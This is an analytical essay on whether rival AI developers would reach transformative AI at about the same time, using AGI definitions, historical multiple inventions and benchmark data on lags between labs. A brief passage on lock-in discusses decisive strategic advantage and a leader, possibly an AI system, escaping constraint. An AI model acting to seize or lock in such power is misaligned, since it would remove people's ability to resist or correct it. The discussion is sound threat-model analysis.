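# Whether several developers would reach transformative AI at about the same time, and what a lead would then be worth

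## What would it mean for several developers to arrive at about the same time?

Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build artificial intelligence that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They release new models every few months, publish some of their methods and keep others secret. Forecasters and policy researchers disagree about how close together the companies will reach this goal. Some expect the leading companies to reach it within weeks or months of one another. Others expect one company to gain a clear lead, and some of them think it could then make that lead permanent. They disagree partly about facts and partly about what counts as "arriving" and how small a gap counts as "about the same time."

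### The finish line

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined the term for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Since the phrase leaves a lot to judgment, he added more concrete conditions, any one of which would probably be enough:

- AI that can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that itself transforms the world
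- AI that can do, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks behind most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, strong enough to drive a transition of that size

None of these requires a machine with the full range of human abilities.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions differ. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that tests frontier models, collects several. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other definitions use economic results, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% annual growth in world output. METR's own definition is AI that can take over nearly all non-manual work and do it as well as an expert, even on difficult projects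 that last months.

The definition of AGI affects which developer counts as first, and whether any does. If AGI means $100 billion in profits, two companies with identical models could reach it years apart because one sells more. If it means 10% growth in world output, the world economy would reach it using all the developers' models together, and no individual company would.

Definitions based only on what a system can do also disagree. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used five families of definition to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the performance-based family. He did the scoring alone, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so his results are better evidence that definitions conflict than of which systems qualify.

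A demanding definition can also make arrival depend on one missing ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts tests that psychologists use on people to score ten abilities, each worth at most 10%, with AGI at 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Those models are old now, but under the same scoring, a developer with nine abilities complete and no long-term memory would be at 90% and would not have reached AGI. The order in which developers arrive could then depend on one discovery.

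*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a profile of a system's performance across ten cognitive faculties, measured against a sample of adults, instead of a single threshold. A system might beat the median adult on all ten, or reach the 99th percentile on all ten, and a different company could be first to each level.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that there is no meaningful threshold to watch for. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion proved that the Manhattan Project had succeeded and affected the world immediately. They expect AGI's arrival to be less obvious and its effects slower, because those effects depend on adoption by businesses and governments, which they think takes decades. People could therefore identify the moment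 of arrival only in retrospect. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect faster change but also doubt that it will come in a single step, and suggest a series of transformations instead.

These objections weaken the idea of a finish line more than they weaken the comparison of developers. On a gradual scale, one can still pick any level and ask when each developer reached it, but the answer may differ from level to level, and being first may mean little. The policy researcher Toner (2026) recommends dropping "AGI" in such arguments and naming the milestone that is expected to change things, such as fully automated AI research and development. That is good advice here, because a milestone that changes the pace of progress also changes what a head start is worth.

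### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier developer is a company whose best model is at or near the highest capability of its day. The model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict each next fragment of an enormous collection of text and code, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, an automatic check or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the approaches that earned high grades more likely. This stage did much to produce "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements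 increasingly come from such work after pretraining, and from letting models use more computing power when they generate answers.

The main inputs are compute, data and algorithms. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Better algorithms raise algorithmic efficiency, which is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. A rival can match these inputs by buying chips, collecting or generating data, and copying or rediscovering algorithms. How far behind it is depends largely on how long each of these takes.

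The best-known developers are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). xAI (Grok) and Meta (Muse Spark) come behind them in the United States, as do DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM) in China. The research organisation Epoch AI scores their models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is, then finds the capability that best explains a model's results. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In the data of 1 September 2026, all 13 models on the record-setting trend since September 2024 came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, ten of them from OpenAI.

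### Calendar lag and capability gap

Two measures describe how far apart two developers are. Calendar lag is the time between one developer reaching a given capability and the other reaching it. Capability gap is the difference in ability between their best models on the same date.

The lag between developers is hard to measure even with good data. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI reached a score of 150 on 7 August 2025 and Google passed it on 18 November, 103 days later. Anthropic released a model on 24 November that scored 149.97, and did not pass 150 until 5 February 2026. Its lag was therefore 182 days, but it would be 109 if the November model counted as reaching 150. The 90% interval for that model's score runs from 148.0 to 152.7, so the extra 73 days result from the exact choice of threshold. These are also release dates, and a company may have had a model for some time before releasing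 it.

The two measures are connected by the speed of progress:

capability gap = calendar lag × pace of progress

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the leading non-reasoning models before and since. At 14 points a year, a two-month lag is a gap of about 2.3 points. At a hypothetical 56 points a year, four times as fast, the same lag would be a gap of about 9.3 points.

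| Pace of progress (ECI points a year) | Gap at a one-month lag | Gap at a two-month lag | Gap at a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 14 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| 56 | 4.7 | 9.3 | 28.0 |

A gap of 2.3 ECI points is hard to detect, because the 90% interval for a single model, GPT-5.5, is about five points wide. A gap of 9.3 points is roughly the distance from Gemini 3 Pro, which set the record in November 2025, to Claude Fable 5, which held it in June 2026. So two companies two months apart can be nearly equal or a clear generation apart, depending on how fast the field is moving. ECI points measure performance on tests, not economic or military usefulness, so they don't show what such a gap would let the leader do.

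The formula doesn't specify whether the time lag or the gap in points stays fixed when progress speeds up. If followers still trail by two months, a fourfold speedup makes the gap in points four times as large. If everyone speeds up together and the gap stays at 2.3 points, followers trail by only about two weeks. Much of the disagreement over whether AI research done by AI would produce a runaway leader is about which of these is closer to the truth.

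### Looking backward and looking forward

A statement such as "company B is five months behind company A" can itself mean two things. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands now. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach today's best. In terms of the gap:

gap = backward-looking lag × leader's recent pace

gap = forward-looking lag × follower's coming pace

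A follower's lag can be measured backward, as the time since the leader was at the follower's level, or forward, as the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if the follower is about to advance as fast as the leader just did. Suppose a leader has gained 9.3 points in the last two months and the follower is where the leader was before that gain. The follower is two months behind by the backward measure. If it advances at 14 points a year, it needs about eight months to reach the leader's present level, and the leader will have advanced further by then.

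The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, worked out both for Kimi K3, a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. A preliminary ECI of 155.5 put K3 between OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, of 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, of 5 March. That gives a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI has since scored K3 higher, at 157.3, which still falls between the same two models. (Companies release models in jumps, so a bracket of this kind is often the most that the data allow. The alternative is to fit a trend line to each side, which gave about six months between the Chinese and American frontiers.)

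Looking forward, scaling01 asked when Moonshot would match Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model launched on 7 April 2026 with an estimated ECI of 161. Moonshot's trend reaches that score around 23 December, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview came out. Some of the difference from the backward figure comes from the starting date. K3 appeared three months after Mythos Preview, and counted from K3's announcement, the wait is a little over five months. The forecast is based on a short trend and an uncertain target score, whose 90% interval runs from 158 to 166.

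Still, the example shows a weakness of the backward measure, which leaves out everything the leader did after passing the follower's current level. K3 would have been the same 4.4 to 5.3 months behind whether Mythos Preview had scored 161 or 181. For a question about arrival, the relevant lag is the forward-looking one, measured from the moment the leader crosses the threshold.

### When a lag is short enough to ignore

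For practical purposes, two developers arrive at about the same time if the lag between them is shorter than the time the leader needs to turn its lead into something rivals cannot undo. No fixed number of days therefore defines the threshold. A rival that arrives six months late is still in time if the leader needs two years, but a rival two months behind is too late if the leader needs only six weeks, even though a benchmark chart would show the two companies as nearly level.

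The general word for a lead that rivals can no longer undo is lock-in, and it can happen to different things.

Capability lock-in means that rivals can never close the gap in ability with the leader. In the usual account, the leader's AI speeds up the development of its own successors, so the leader keeps improving faster than everyone else. A follower might still reach any given level eventually, but the gap would keep growing.

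Power is locked in when others can no longer resist or constrain the leader, whether the leader is a company, a state or an AI system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage. A participant in KatjaGrace's online reading group (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014) summarises this as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that even gradual progress could lead to such an advantage, and disputes the view that rivals only slightly less powerful than the frontrunner would combine to hold it back.

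Market lock-in means that customers, revenue and investment stay with the leader even after a rival offers an equally good model. Customers may have built their software and habits around the leader's product, or investors may have stopped funding its rivals.

Capability, market dominance and power do not guarantee one another. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on what people allow the system to do. Similarly, in KatjaGrace's reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing other people's.

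Some kinds of lock-in also take longer than others, so the same lag can count as arriving at about the same time for one kind but not for another. A company that arrives four months late might find that the largest customers have already rebuilt their systems around the leader's product, while the leader still has no means of coercing anyone. The late company would then have lost the market, even though the two arrived at about the same time as far as power is concerned.

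## Why expect several developers to arrive together?

Developers who rely on the same knowledge and tools are more likely to reach transformative AI at about the same time than developers who each have to find their own. The case for convergence rests on four claims. First, once the knowledge and tools for an invention exist, several people usually reach it. Second, AI developers work from mostly the same knowledge and tools. Third, their remaining differences, such as money, chips and a few private methods, put them months apart rather than years. Fourth, the last step to transformative AI will come from the same kind of progress, without a discovery that one developer makes and the others miss. The evidence is strongest for the first claim, which draws on past inventions, and weakest for the fourth.

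### Inventions with several inventors

Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office with his own telephone design. When several people invent the same thing at about the same time, sociologists call it a multiple. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 of them. Their cases run from 1420 to 1901, according to Kelly (2010), and include the steamboat, which five men claimed to have invented, and the electric railway, which at least six did. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

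The sociologist Robert Merton made this into a general theory. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" and that those with a single discoverer are the exceptions that need explaining. A discovery can look unique only because everyone else working on it stopped once it was published. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) argued that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem. He warned that nobody knew how many investigators were enough. Historians usually know who succeeded, but not how many others tried and failed.

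In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley (2011), a legal scholar, used the theory to criticise patent law, which assumes that important inventions are rare feats. He claimed that two or more teams independently developed almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time. He gave several reasons. Many inventors see the same demand. A component becomes good enough for everyone at once, as when better batteries make a new class of portable device possible. Inventions also build on earlier ones, so people who have reached the same step tend to take the next at about the same time. And physics allows only certain designs to work. Most of this applies to AI, since developers compete for the same customers, buy each new generation of chips and improve on last year's models.

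Chance can produce multiples too. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, in *Creativity in Science* (2004), treats discovery as mainly a random process of combining ideas, which logic, genius and the spirit of the age can help or constrain. In the simplest chance model, many people make many attempts, each with a small probability of success, and the number of people who make a given discovery follows a Poisson distribution. If possible discoveries have one discoverer each on average, 37% would have none, 37% would have one, and 26% would have two or more. About 42% of the discoveries made would therefore be multiples. But people would miss more than a third of the discoveries within their reach, so a long list of multiples doesn't prove that inventions are inevitable.

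### What counts as the same invention, and how often it happens

Some of Lemley's critics think he matched inventions too loosely. IPBiz's *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016) objects to his unstated assumption that "simultaneous" inventors had the same invention and that one could stand in for another. In IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), John Howells and Ron Katznelson dispute his facts about Edison, the Wright brothers, Watt and others. Lemley rejected their critique in *Lemley Responds* (2011).

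The share of inventions that count as multiples depends on the definition. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) searched for plausibly independent efforts behind each of about 190 historically important inventions from 1800 to 1970. He accepted three kinds of evidence: an earlier description of a mechanism that could have worked, a serious attempt to build the invention, or a second success or near-success. Counting all three, 105 of the inventions, or 55%, were multiples. Counting only successes and near-successes, 72 were, or 38%. The broader count includes loose cases such as the transistor. Julius Lilienfeld patented a similar idea in 1926, but he probably never built a working device, and Bell Labs filed its own patent only in 1948.

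Even the stricter count is little evidence that developers would arrive within weeks or months of each other. Among Potter's examples, the first two jet engines ran in 1938 and 1939, and two inventors produced different steam turbines in 1882 and 1884. These gaps are short by the standards of industrial history, but a two-year gap in AI would leave a developer several generations of models behind.

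Lists of famous cases also suffer from selection. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that they show only that multiples can happen, and he gathered studies that try to measure the rate:

- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. Assuming that people were on average halfway through, Clancy puts the risk at about 2.5% per project.
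- In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every finished protein model in a shared database, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.
- American patent examiners decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first between 1998 and 2014, against about 6.3 million successful applications. That is 0.02%, even if every dispute was a true multiple.

These rates are far below Potter's, but they cover ordinary research, while his list contains only inventions that changed history. Clancy finds that many more researchers pursue work they expect to matter. In the protein database, the most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the chance that somebody else makes a discovery is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody else has made it after 20 years is 54–67%. At 10% a year, it is 12%.

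Many companies are openly trying to build AGI, so the higher rates are the better guide to whether more than one will succeed. They may be a poor guide to whether more than one will find any particular method along the way. Clancy thinks the fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people look for them, and an obscure training method that turns out to be essential could be one of these. Potter doubts that the problem is large, since his list includes inventions of that kind and multiples are still common in it, but he calls this weak evidence.

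### Lags in races between states

Races between governments have better dates than most inventions. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom tabulated the years in which different countries acquired strategic technologies, among them nuclear weapons, satellites and human spaceflight. For the United States and the Soviet Union, the dates of four such firsts give these lags:

| Achievement | First | Second | Lag |
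|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Thermonuclear test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 23 days |

These lags also depend on how closely the achievements are matched. The Soviet device of 1953 did not use the American two-stage design, and the Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb in November 1955, three years after the United States. Alan Shepard's flight in May 1961 did not reach orbit. John Glenn orbited the Earth in February 1962, ten months after Yuri Gagarin. By the stricter definitions, the lags are about four years, three years, four months and ten months.

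Four cases are too few to establish a typical lag, and the competitors were not independent. Soviet spies had obtained American bomb designs, for example. Still, the lags were shortest in spaceflight, where the second country needed only months to follow because both had already done most of the hard engineering by building large missiles that could carry a satellite or a capsule.

### Independence does not produce close arrivals

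The word "independent" in the literature on multiples can suggest that separate searches naturally finish together. A simple probability model shows otherwise.

Suppose four laboratories search separately for the same missing method. Each laboratory's waiting time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of five years. This means that its chance of success in the next month stays the same, however long it has already been searching. With four laboratories at work, the first success comes after 5/4 years on average, or 15 months. The other three are then in the same position as at the start, so the average wait for the next success is

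mean gap between first and second = 5 years ÷ 3 = 20 months

The third laboratory arrives 30 months after the second on average, and the fourth five years after that. The chance that the second arrives within three months of the first is only 14%. More competitors would shorten the average gap between the first two, but slowly. With *n* laboratories the gap is five years divided by *n* − 1, so it would take 31 laboratories to reduce it to two months.

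Now suppose that the four laboratories follow one shared trend. Better chips, more data and widely known methods help all of them advance, and the other three stay two, five and nine months behind the leader. The gap between the first two is then two months whether the leader reaches transformative AI in two years or in twenty. Forecasters can therefore be very unsure when transformative AI will arrive and still be fairly confident that several developers will reach it at about the same time.

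The exponential distribution suits a chance discovery better than a large engineering project, whose finish date is usually more predictable. Suppose instead that each laboratory's date follows a normal distribution around the same central date, with a standard deviation of six months. If their delays are independent, the first two laboratories finish about 4.4 months apart on average. But separate laboratories would have the same central date only if they shared most of what determines it.

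Someone unsure which model applies, who puts 80% on the shared trend and 20% on the separate search for a missing method, should expect a mean gap of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 months. The separate search contributes 4 months of that, despite its lower probability. The case for convergence therefore depends heavily on whether some necessary step is something the developers don't share.

### What the developers share

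Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, described several of the shared inputs to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. Together with the hardware, they make up most of what a developer needs:

- Chips. A handful of companies design the most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them. A new generation reaches several developers at about the same time, although American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy.
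- Published science. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, in 2017, and anyone could build on it. Sutskever recalled that no experiment in that paper used more than 64 of the processors of the day, so a company can test a new idea without the largest computers in the world.
- A common recipe and common data. Once developers learned that more compute and data reliably gave better models, Sutskever said, they all did the same thing, until there were "more companies than ideas". He thinks pretrained models resemble one another because companies train them on the same data.
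- Staff and investors. Researchers change employers and take their experience with them. Sutskever had worked at Google and OpenAI before starting his company, and one of his co-founders there left for Meta. Investors also back several competitors at once, and Safe Superintelligence raised $3 billion while its plan for making money was still open.

These inputs are only partly shared. Sutskever said that differences between models begin to appear after pretraining, because companies do their reinforcement learning differently. As reinforcement learning grows in importance, developers may have less in common than they did when pretraining mattered most. He also said that when everyone uses the same recipe, compute becomes one of the main differences between them. In the model above, a shared recipe puts developers on the same trend, and their unequal supplies of chips help set the offsets.

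The First World War offers a rough test of whether shared information keeps separate groups working on similar topics. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose study Clancy describes, compared the titles of scientific papers from the two sides. Before 1914, an American paper resembled the closest papers from Germany and its allies about as much as it resembled the closest American ones. The war then delayed enemy journals by more than a year, and the share of citations going to the other side fell by 85%. The two sides' topics moved further apart each year of the war. They stopped diverging once journals circulated again, though they did not fully converge. War also changes what scientists want to study, so lost communication may not explain all of the divergence, but the result fits the idea that researchers make the same discoveries partly because they read the same work.

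If we ask only whether rivals will have the technology, it doesn't matter whether they discover it independently. Potter left out purely derivative efforts, such as Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanising rubber, which Hancock apparently began to develop after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's product. A historian of invention has good reason to exclude Hancock, but a developer that catches up by studying a rival's product still has the technology. The spread of techniques can therefore produce near-simultaneous arrival even where multiple discovery would not.

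### Who expects it

Sutskever told Patel that the most likely outcome for superintelligence was "multiple such AIs being created roughly at the same time". He pointed to the record so far, in which one company makes an advance, others scramble to produce something similar, and competition pushes prices down. He expected companies to specialise after that, because a company that had spent heavily on becoming excellent in one field would be expensive to imitate.

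Sutskever's wider view makes the prediction harder to defend. He believes that current methods will improve for a while and then stall, and that nobody yet knows how to build a system that learns as well as a person. He put such a system 5 to 20 years away. If he is right, the shared recipe that makes today's models similar will not produce it, and the developers are more like the four laboratories searching separately. Patel raised a version of this objection, arguing that if one company found such a learner first, it could set copies of it to learn every job in the economy, leaving rivals no niche to specialise in. Sutskever called the argument valid but said he had a strong intuition that this would not happen.

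He did give one reason why the followers might be quick. The first success would show rivals that something different was possible, though not how it worked, and they would start trying to work it out. Suppose that in the model above, the first success cuts the average search time for each of the three remaining laboratories from five years to 18 months, because they now know roughly where to look. The mean gap between first and second then falls from 20 months to six. The size of that cut is a guess, and it would be smaller if the leader kept its system secret. Sutskever also has a stake in the answer, because his company has far less money than its largest rivals and is counting on a different technical approach.

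Others expect something similar because of how they think AI progresses. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since his 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI will advance through many modest innovations spread across many organisations, so one project is unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Paul Christiano expects that before anyone builds an AI with enormous effects, someone will have built one that is slightly worse, so the first developer's rivals should already have something useful. Neither argument implies a particular lag, and a rival with a "slightly worse" system could be two weeks or a year behind.

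### Where the comparison with past inventions is weakest

Individuals and small workshops could develop the telephone and the steamboat. Between 1786 and 1831, inventors in England and Scotland alone made more than 30 attempts to build a mechanical reaper. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, which means far fewer groups can try each promising approach at full scale. These companies employ many more people than a nineteenth-century inventor did, but a company's staff may all follow the same plan. Merton worried that reducing the number of separate attempts could make a discovery "anything but inevitable".

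Secrecy is another difference. Lemley cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr's view that simultaneous invention comes from broad access to a common base of knowledge and is rare when people guard what they know. AI developers still share a great deal, but they increasingly withhold the details of their best methods. Sutskever said he had opinions about how to make machines learn as efficiently as people, but declined to explain them because companies no longer discuss every idea freely. A few years of such secrecy could have some of the same effects on AI research that the war had on science.

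The largest difference between earlier inventions and transformative AI is that AI might help its developer build the next version. Robert Fulton's steamboat and Bell's telephone could not do their inventors' research. In the races between states, the leader's bomb or satellite likewise did little to speed up the next one, so the second country could catch up while the first worked at an ordinary human pace. An AI system that can do AI research might shorten the leader's next step before any rival has completed the previous one. Neither Ogburn and Thomas's list nor Bostrom's table contains an invention of that kind.

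## How far apart have the leading developers been so far?

Released models give more direct evidence than past inventions of how far apart AI developers might finish, because independent organisations test most of them and the release dates are public. On the broadest index, rivals have typically taken about three and a half months to match a record set by OpenAI, the company that has led most often. A larger group of companies has recently been about half a year behind the frontier. Estimates for Chinese developers range from almost level to nine months behind, mainly because people measure different things.

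### Who has held the record

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes account of each benchmark's slope as well as its difficulty, as scaling01 explains. The difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and the slope is how sharply scores rise around that point. In the usual form of this kind of statistical model:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model can therefore get an ECI score without taking every test.

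GPT-4 had the highest score for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI's o1 held the top score for the second-longest time, a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and that the median top-scoring model led for about seven weeks.

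This sounds like a very close race, but in many of the 17 changes a company replaced its own model. GPT-5.3 Codex took the record from GPT-5.2 Pro, for example, and lost it to GPT-5.4 Pro, and OpenAI made all three. A recount by developer, using Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, leaves nine changes:

| Developer | Took the record | Lost it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 29 February 2024 | 352 |
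| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 9 April 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 200 |
| Google DeepMind | 31 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 180 |
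| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | still held it on 1 September | 84 so far |

Excluding GPT-4's year in first place and Anthropic's unfinished stay there, the median stay is 78 days. That figure still makes the lead look more evenly shared than it was, because OpenAI was out of first place for only 39 days in the 21 months from September 2024 to June 2026.

How long a company's record stood before a different company matched it is a better measure of its lead than how long the company held the top score, because a company can stay on top by raising its own record just before rivals reach it. OpenAI set ten records between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. A rival took 42 to 216 days to match a record, with a median of 108. The longest wait, for o3, depends on a very small difference, because xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of o3's score after 84 days.

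Five of those ten records belong to OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use more computing power on each answer. Excluding these versions shrinks OpenAI's margins, but the same companies still hold the record on the same dates.

### How many of the lead changes are real

Most of the 17 changes of record holder are too small to be sure of. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval for nearly every score, and the intervals of the old and new record holders overlap in all but two of the changes. The two exceptions were in September 2024, when o1-mini beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.6 points, and that December, when o1 beat o1-mini by 6.0. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no interval because its score fixes the scale.) Both came with the first reasoning models, but only the September change moved the record from one company to another. The other eight times the record moved between companies, the margin was between 0.3 and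 2.8 points.

Requiring that two scores' intervals not overlap is a strict test of whether the scores differ. Scores on the same benchmarks share some of their error, so a two-point difference may be better established than the separate intervals suggest.

Revisions are another reason for doubt. Epoch AI's scores change as more results come in, and some changes have reversed the order at the top. In Epoch AI's data to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 Pro. In the September 2026 data it is two points behind, so only the later version shows the lead changing hands in December 2025. Epoch AI's May 2026 data gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a score of 156.6, which would have made Google the leader for two weeks in February and March. The September data puts its score at 154.6, which removes that two-week lead entirely.

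It is often impossible to say which company was ahead in a particular month. This is evidence that at least the top two or three were close, though some other developers of large models were further behind.

### The companies behind the leaders

On 1 September 2026, two companies were well ahead of the rest. The table gives each company's best ECI score and the time between the record first reaching that score and the company releasing its model.

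| Developer | Best model | ECI | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | set the record |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | set the record |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 4.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 6.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 5.9 |

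Six companies are within about two points of one another, which is less than the width of a single model's interval, so their order means little. The drop of more than four points from OpenAI to Moonshot is more likely to be real.

Three of the six, Google, xAI and Meta, are American, and they were about as far behind as the best Chinese companies. "The gap between the United States and China" is therefore mostly a gap between two companies and everyone else. The leading pair can also change. Google held the record as recently as December 2025. Its entry in the table comes from its smaller Flash line because it had released no larger model that scored higher.

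### Open-weight models

Several Chinese companies let anyone download the trained parameters of their best models, so the lag of these open-weight models roughly indicates how far behind Chinese developers are. The lag also matters in itself, because a model's abilities are no longer exclusive to one company once the model is public.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model lagged the record holder by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Epoch measured the lag on each day as the time since the latest date on which the record holder was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. To test for significance, it repeatedly resampled its benchmark results at random and recalculated every score. It counted the open model as having caught up if that model came out ahead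 in at least 5% of the resamples.

The 5% rule is generous to the follower, because an open model can count as level even if it is very probably worse. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher, the average rose to six months. The gap in points suggests something similar. Open models were 8 points behind on average, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, and the leaders were gaining about 14 points a year:

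8 points ÷ 14 points a year = 0.57 years, or about 7 months

The four-month figure is therefore closer to a lower bound than to a middle estimate. Epoch also says it may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

*How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, tried to measure the effect of private tests. It uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, and sets a series of score thresholds on each, usually 5 percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold is the time between a closed model first crossing it and an open model doing so. It puts the current lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. In both groups, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

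This is probably because developers of open models train more heavily for public tests, or fail to keep test questions out of their training data. But private tests have biases too. To protect their questions, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a poorly configured host can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to some FrontierMath material, which may have helped closed models cross thresholds early. The true lag could therefore be shorter than eight to ten months, although the post also suggests it may be longer on real work.

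Government tests of hacking ability give figures in the same range. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a task with 32 steps across about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On this task, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

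AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. It gave less weight to the network result because it has fewer such tests, and because a model may get stuck in them if it lacks hacking skill or if it cannot sustain a long plan. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

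It is unclear whether the lag has kept shrinking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the next in the series, six to seven months behind on a version of the ECI built from cyber tests. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the two figures do not establish a trend.

### The conflicting figures for China

The estimates most favourable to China express the gap as a percentage. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 6% behind the best American ones in June 2026, down from 9% in May and 10–15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%.

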